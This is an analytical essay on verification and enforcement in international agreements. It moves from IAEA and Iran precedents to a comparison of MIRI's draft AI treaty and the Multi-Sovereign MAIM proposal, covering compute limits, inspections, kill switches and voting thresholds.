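The WTO relies on injured states to notice breaches. Arms control treaties often provide for inspections, which governments usually carry out themselves. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), produced in a short research project run by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, focuses on who does the checking. It covers 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements between 1959 and 2015.

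| Who verifies | Agreements between two states | Agreements among more states |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%) | 53% |
| An institution | 3 of 61 mechanisms (5%) | 47% |

Institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for one state to challenge another's compliance, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most in hostile situations. That is plausible, but 13 is a small number, and the figures cover what treaties provided for, not how well those provisions worked. Challenge inspections were also concentrated in agreements among many states, which generally use institutions more.

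One proposal is to start with agreements between two governments to oversee AI laboratories, while building towards an international inspectorate. Inspectors from institutions have tended to get access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other have examined particular items more closely. An AI treaty might need both kinds of inspection, to search for hidden data centres and to examine the chips inside known ones.

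The IAEA is the best-known inspectorate, but it can punish a state only by cutting off IAEA assistance and membership rights. Its inspectors check nuclear material and report to its director general. Its 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a state has broken its obligations and reports violations to the UN Security Council, which may then order states to apply sanctions.

Under this procedure, two political bodies must approve a report before anyone is punished, which can stop correct reports as well as mistaken ones. If inspectors detect 80 per cent of breaches, the Board confirms 80 per cent of those, and the Council acts on half of the confirmed cases, only 32 per cent of breaches lead to a sanction. To deter a breach that gains 2 points, the sanction would have to impose a loss of more than 6.25 points.

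In 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Council, which imposed sanctions that December. In 2011 it reported Syria over a suspected secret reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council did nothing. The Board had found both countries in breach of their obligations, but the states that had to act on its findings agreed to sanction only Iran.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If a participating state complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September. Russia and China said the step was invalid and refused to recognise it. Even when a treaty stops a veto from blocking a decision, it can't make states carry out that decision.

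A common judge also does not stop states from acting alone. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and the next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites. The Board had not authorised force, and Israel acted on its own intelligence and for its own reasons. Iran nevertheless accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and suspended cooperation with it. Inspectors who depend on a state's consent can lose access because of what other states do, whether or not those states are acting on the inspectors' findings.

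### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly below the scale of many advanced models in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

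The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would soon make these limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop below one chip within three years to give the same protection. If inspectors could no longer find the project, it would not matter how the other jobs were divided.

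An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips, monitor their use and collect reports. This body could tighten the limits at once in an emergency, but each change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval, and either Council member could veto the body's decisions. Both countries would continue to check each other with their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement so that neither country has to rely on the common body or give up more independence than necessary.

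MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes what happens after a suspected breach. The accused state has five days to answer an inquiry. The Council can act as arbitrator and, if it confirms the breach, demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. States can also take "protective actions" if they have credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. These range from trade restrictions and visa bans to targeted cyber or military attacks. A state may use force only in an emergency or after other methods have failed. It must explain itself publicly, limit the harm to others and stop when the dangerous activity stops. The Council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate.

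These rules slow an exchange down and let the target know why it was attacked, which covert sabotage under the original MAIM might not do. They could also reduce mistakes about smaller states, since the United States and China would both have to agree before the Council found a smaller state guilty.

The system is weakest where it matters most, between the two leading powers, the United States and China. Under the Council's general rule of consensus, either could block a finding against itself unless the rules on disputes made an exception. The other would then have to rely on its own evidence and protective actions. Between these two states, the draft therefore works much like a retaliation pact with better information. The review of an attack has the same defect, since the attacker may be able to veto the verdict. The verdict also comes only after the damage.

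The rules of proof also make some errors more serious. The draft treats any AI development that exceeds its limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the judge doesn't have to prove what a government intended. But if A's engineers trained an oversized weather model without approval, A would be guilty of the most serious breach in the treaty, and other states might think they had grounds for an attack.

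Smaller states give up more control than the two leaders. They must accept limits they can't veto, although the Council may admit other members or invite states to its discussions. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and they anticipate that the Council may later include other powerful states or states with particular leverage over AI development. A biased Council could still overlook the leaders' breaches while punishing other states for theirs. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to help the others make sure that it kept no means of building superintelligence.

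### Multi-Sovereign MAIM

Multi-Sovereign MAIM would give a central body far more power than MIRI's technical body, but would also give states ways to stop it. The central body, an international organisation, would gather most of the computing power for advanced AI at a few remote, closely watched sites. It would develop AI there and let member states use the results for approved purposes. Its government would be modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss.

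The central body would respond to a breach in stages. A minor offender would lose access to the most advanced models, a more serious one to all advanced models, and the worst offenders to much of their general computing power. Harsher steps would need the votes of more members.

If enough states agreed, they could also switch off dangerous computing sites remotely, even against the central body's wishes. The suggested threshold is about 30 per cent of members, but it remains open whether it should be above half. In extreme cases, a state with the necessary weapons could destroy a site by itself. The sites would be far from cities to limit deaths.

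With several independent ways to stop a project, a guilty state would find it hard to protect one by bribing the central body or winning over a few friends. But each of them could also be used against an innocent project. Suppose there are ten members, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm about a given site in a year. The chance that at least three have one in the same year, enough to reach 30 per cent, is about 0.01 per cent. If four members can also attack alone, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of those four is 3.9 per cent. Not every false alarm would lead to an attack, but the right to act alone removes much of the protection the vote provides. If the members share faulty monitoring software, the vote may not protect the site either.

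The threshold also affects escalation. At 30 per cent, two rival blocs of three states could each switch off the other's sites, and automated switches might let them do it within seconds. If the threshold were above half, two separate blocs couldn't both reach it, so they couldn't exchange shutdowns this way. But a majority could then protect its own dangerous project from the switch, which the low threshold is meant to prevent.

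Small states would gain power from the low threshold. Three of them could stop a project belonging to the strongest member, even if they had no other leverage over it. They could also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as getting a better share of computing time. The paper argues that the threshold would keep any single state or handful of states from abusing the switch, but in a small organisation a handful of states is enough to reach 30 per cent.

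If the central body itself became biased or fell under one state's control, members could use the switches and, as a last resort, missiles. This gives them a stronger check than they would have over most imagined enforcers. It works only if the switches don't depend on software the central body controls, and if the state hosting a site doesn't treat a strike there as an act of war. A strike would also come too late if the body had already copied its best model to computers elsewhere.
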